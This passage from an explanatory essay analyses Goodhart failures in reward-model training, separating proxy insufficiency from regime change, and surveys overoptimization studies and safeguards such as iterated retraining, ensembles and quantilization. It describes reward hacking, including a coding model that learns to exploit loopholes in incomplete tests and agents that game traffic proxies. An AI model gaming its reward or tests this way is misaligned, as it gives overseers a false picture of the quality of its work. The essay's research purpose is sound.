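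The match is imperfect, because a transfer failure happens when something changes between learning and acting. The top of the atmospheric boundary layer was already there while the planner studied winds near the ground. If the planner concluded that the rule held at every height, when it held only at low altitudes, the belief was false from the start and this is a learning failure. Shovelain and Bagiński consider the difference between learning and transfer unimportant for their purposes when the error is about structure, since the agent needs a model that works at the time of action either way.

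Not every extremal failure is what Shovelain and Bagiński call a functional error. Manheim's rocket engineers left out a relevant variable, which Shovelain and Bagiński would count as an error of structure.

Their typology also has no obvious place for selection. They attribute transfer failures to a changed environment or to other processes working against the agent, and non-interference failures to side effects of the agent's own actions. When a planner picks the highest site on a list, neither the planner nor anyone else has changed the wind.

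## What the distinction implies for AI systems trained on a proxy

Developers who train a language model on human judgements are in much the same position as the planner. Training changes which answers the model gives, but not how good each answer is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is the proxy, the quality people want is the goal, and the ordinary region is the set of answers like those that people compared.

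If the reward model is insufficient, more comparisons or a larger reward model should delay the damage. If the regime instead changes beyond the compared answers, more comparisons of the same kind should not help, and the goal should break down in a way that cannot be predicted from ordinary data. The existing experiments were not designed to distinguish the two subtypes, so their results can only favour one over the other.

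### Smooth curves from a fixed standard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human judgements were too expensive to collect at every level of optimization. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels to serve as proxies.

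They optimized against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself. They measured optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. Two formulas fitted the average gold score:

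Best-of-n: G = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β log d)

The best-of-n formula has the same shape as the earlier curve, G = M − 0.02M², with d in place of M. It peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the reward model gives longer answers higher scores even where extra length no longer helps. They link regressional Goodhart to α, which is smaller than the slope of the proxy score.

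Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Both results would be expected under model insufficiency. There was also weak evidence that reward models with equal accuracy on ordinary comparisons performed equally well under optimization, regardless of size. If a change in regime had caused the damage, it should have had little relation to accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

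The best-of-n formula, which Gao and colleagues chose using values of n up to 1,000, also predicted the results for n up to 60,000. This is a smaller extrapolation than it sounds, because d grows only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

These results favour insufficiency but do not rule out a change in regime. A larger set of comparisons contains more rare answers, so it both widens the ordinary region and describes it more accurately. Some of the improvement could come from answers that already lie beyond a boundary.

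### Sudden drops and hidden boundaries

Sudden failures might seem better evidence for a change in regime. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports experiments in which agents were trained on nine faulty proxies to control traffic, set pandemic restrictions, dose insulin and play an Atari game. The experiments varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. As the agents became more capable, the true reward fell for five of the proxies, and for four of these the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour. The true reward fell for only one of the four proxies that misweighted the right ingredients, but for four of the five that measured something different or covered only part of the system.

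In one traffic case, cars merged from a slip road onto a busy highway. The owner wanted short journeys, but the proxy was average speed. Smaller neural networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped those cars on the slip road so the highway traffic never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the stopped cars were stuck.

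Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the slip road, and each has 2 kilometres to travel. If the slip-road car merges, all 20 drive at 20 metres per second and arrive in 100 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 can drive at 22 metres per second and arrive in 91 seconds. The average speed rises to 20.9 metres per second, but if we count the stopped car's journey as 1,000 seconds, the average journey time rises to 136 seconds.

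These figures do not depend on the size of the network. The relationship between speed and journey time stayed fixed, and the larger network jumped to a different way of driving. An optimizer on the smooth curve that jumped from M = 10 to M = 50 would also cause a sudden drop in the goal, from 8 to 0. In another traffic experiment, Pan and colleagues let the agents control acceleration more finely. The true reward fell while the proxy stayed about the same, so the agents can hardly have crossed a boundary in the proxy.

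One could still call the blocked slip road a new regime, because a different process produces the high speed, much as a disease produced Wadlow's height. But the suddenness is not evidence of a new regime. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends will not catch every failure, and this holds for both subtypes.

A change in regime can also produce a smooth decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies selection among a model's answers after training. To create a boundary between regimes in one test, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the top few per cent, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. Under best-of-n sampling, the average true reward rose and then declined as n grew.

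A simple example shows why the boundary stops being visible. Let the proxy be an answer's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The goal equals the proxy up to 0.95, then falls linearly to 0 at a rank of 1.

| Answers drawn | Chance that the winner is above 0.95 | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.48 |
| 6 | 26% | 0.72 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.58 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.34 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.19 |

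The average mixes winners from both sides of the boundary, and the mixture changes gradually. An owner who saw only the averages would find a hump much like the ones Gao and colleagues measured, so their smooth curves are weaker evidence for insufficiency than they look. To find the boundary, the owner would have to plot individual answers against their proxy scores.

Khalaf and colleagues list four shapes for the average true reward as selection strengthens: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem says that the average changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose an answer's true reward equals its proxy rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, up to 0.9, is 0 from there to 0.999, and is 1 above that. The average true reward then rises, falls and rises again, from 0.41 for a single answer to 0.50 for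 the best of 3, 0.05 for the best of 50 and 0.99 for the best of 5,000. An owner who finds one peak therefore can't assume that it is the only one. For best-of-n sampling, the theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy rises.

### Locating the breaking point

Khalaf and colleagues also offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the strength of selection at which the true reward peaks. It needs a sample of answers with known true rewards, perhaps from a more expensive judge. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

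Whether strong optimization helps or harms depends largely on the tails of the proxy's error, but Majka and El-Mhamdi showed that a lighter tail is not always safer. In their example, the error depends on the goal, and the average value of the goal is 1 before selection. Once the proxy threshold is ten times the smallest possible error, that average is roughly 0.01 if the density of the error falls with the cube of its size, and roughly 0.001 if it falls with the fourth power, which is a lighter tail. The lighter tail gives a worse result because large errors go with low values of the goal, and an equally large error goes with an even lower value when the tail is lighter.

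Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can write a formula for everything people want from a general-purpose system. Without one, nobody can specify the proxy's error or know its tail, so nobody can calculate where further optimization starts to do harm. They conclude that developers need to limit optimization, and suggest stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

People can judge answers without a formula for what they want, and with enough judgements they can find a peak. So even if nobody can write down the goal, it doesn't follow that nobody can locate its peak. The argument that nobody can locate it is strongest for changes in regime, where judgements of ordinary answers don't help. Even there, a developer who cannot locate the breaking point does not know how early to stop.

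More recent experiments suggest other sources of warning. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased an AI judge to give a bonus to answers with a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The bonus applied from the first training step, so the relationship between proxy and goal never changed. The trained model began to exploit the bonus between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings, and never did in the other two.

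Data from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, gave some indication of when it would begin. Wang and colleagues compared the odds that good and bad answers had the rewarded feature. In three settings the odds were similar, and exploitation began by step 116. In two settings the odds for good answers were little more than half those for bad ones, and exploitation began only after step 450. But six cases is a small sample, and the researchers could make this comparison only because they knew which feature to look for.

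In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found a warning sign of exploitation that did not depend on data about the goal. They trained a model to write programs that passed an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes. Its pass rate reached 0.86 on these tests, but on the complete tests it peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. During training, they asked the model whether given programs solved the task, whether the tests would accept them, and why. The model got better at answering these questions before it began to exploit the tests regularly, and its scores predicted when exploitation would begin and how severe it would be. A model that reasons about gaps in its tests is close to adversarial Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to show.

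The timing of a failure also depends on the model's other ways of earning reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models that had turned to legitimate solutions went back to exploiting their reward sooner when researchers let fewer correct solutions count in each training step. The same flaw in a proxy can therefore cause an early failure, a late one or none, so timing alone does not identify the subtype.

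### Matching safeguards to the subtypes

Extra comparisons of ordinary answers help only against model insufficiency. Retraining can help with both subtypes, because people judge answers from the latest version of the language model, so the data include the new kinds of answers it produces. With a change in regime, though, these data are collected only after the model has entered the new regime.

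Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. If developers cover a total distance d in k equal rounds and retrain the reward model each time, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Added together, the rounds give:

G = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining thus adds βd log k to the gold score and doesn't change the α term, so it should reduce extremal but not regressional Goodhart. Going from one round to two should help as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances are additive across rounds.

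Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of retraining, again with a large reward model in place of people. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the gains faded after three rounds and some overoptimization remained. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Restarting each round from the original language model also helped, because models that continued from an overoptimized version were hard to recover. Learning about a boundary by crossing it is acceptable only when the damage is reversible, as it is for developers who can reload an old copy of a model but not for the fishers in Manheim's example, who cannot restore the sea.

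Another safeguard is to train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In the curve example, a straight line and a quadratic nearly agree on the ordinary data but diverge beyond it, so the disagreement would alert the owner. In the regime example, models trained on plenty of data from below the boundary would all miss the drop. More of that data would make them agree more closely without making them more accurate above the boundary. Models can also share errors in the insufficiency case, for instance if they are all straight lines.

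In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging several small reward models was not significantly better than using the latest one. Ensembles of larger reward models did better and nearly matched the results from pooled data. Wolf and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, whose title includes the claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim advised developers not to allow unconstrained optimization of a fixed metric, and to move slowly and check the results externally, especially when they leave the sampled range. He considered regressional and extremal failures avoidable mistakes. His advice to move slowly works best against model insufficiency, where there is usually some warning. In a change of regime, small steps limit how far developers go past the boundary, but even the first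 step across may cause harm.

Small changes in training can also produce large changes in behaviour, as in the example of the cars on the slip road. Staying close to the original model is not enough either, because a proxy can have large errors near the starting point, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. In one of Wahi's cases, a revised prompt adopted an AI judge's favoured vocabulary and raised the pass rate on one criterion from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. External checks therefore need to begin before the system reaches unfamiliar conditions.

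Quantilization, which MIRI announced in 2015, limits the damage from a proxy's errors without requiring the owner to know where they are. The owner starts with a trusted distribution of options, such as actions weighted by how likely a person would be to take them. A quantilizer keeps the top fraction f, as ranked by the proxy, and picks from it at random.

MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, part of *Embedded Agency*, gives a bound on the error. Suppose the proxy's average error over the trusted distribution is at most c. Keeping only the top fraction f of options makes each remaining one 1/f times as likely as before, so the expected overestimation is at most c/f, even if all the error lies among the remaining options. With c = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 for the top tenth and 1 for the top hundredth. Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound of nc, because it makes no option more than n times as likely.

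The same bound applies to both subtypes because it holds whatever the shape of the error. Suppose one option in 800 lies beyond a boundary where the proxy is 8 too high, and the proxy is exact everywhere else. The average error is 8/800, or 0.01. If the faulty options have the highest proxy values, they make up one in 80 of the top tenth, where the expected overestimation is 0.1, and one in 8 of the top hundredth, where it is 1. Both values are the largest the bound allows.

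The difference between the subtypes matters again when the owner tries to estimate c. In this example, an owner who checked 500 options from the trusted distribution would have a more than 50% chance of finding no error, and might conclude that c was zero. If the same average error came from a gentle curve, it would be spread over many more options, and accurate checks would be more likely to find it.

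The owner also has to obtain a trusted distribution and decide how much error to accept. Lowering f may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games because the risk can multiply. Ten successive choices from the top tenth can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. A quantilizer that builds or modifies other agents has no special reason to make them quantilizers.
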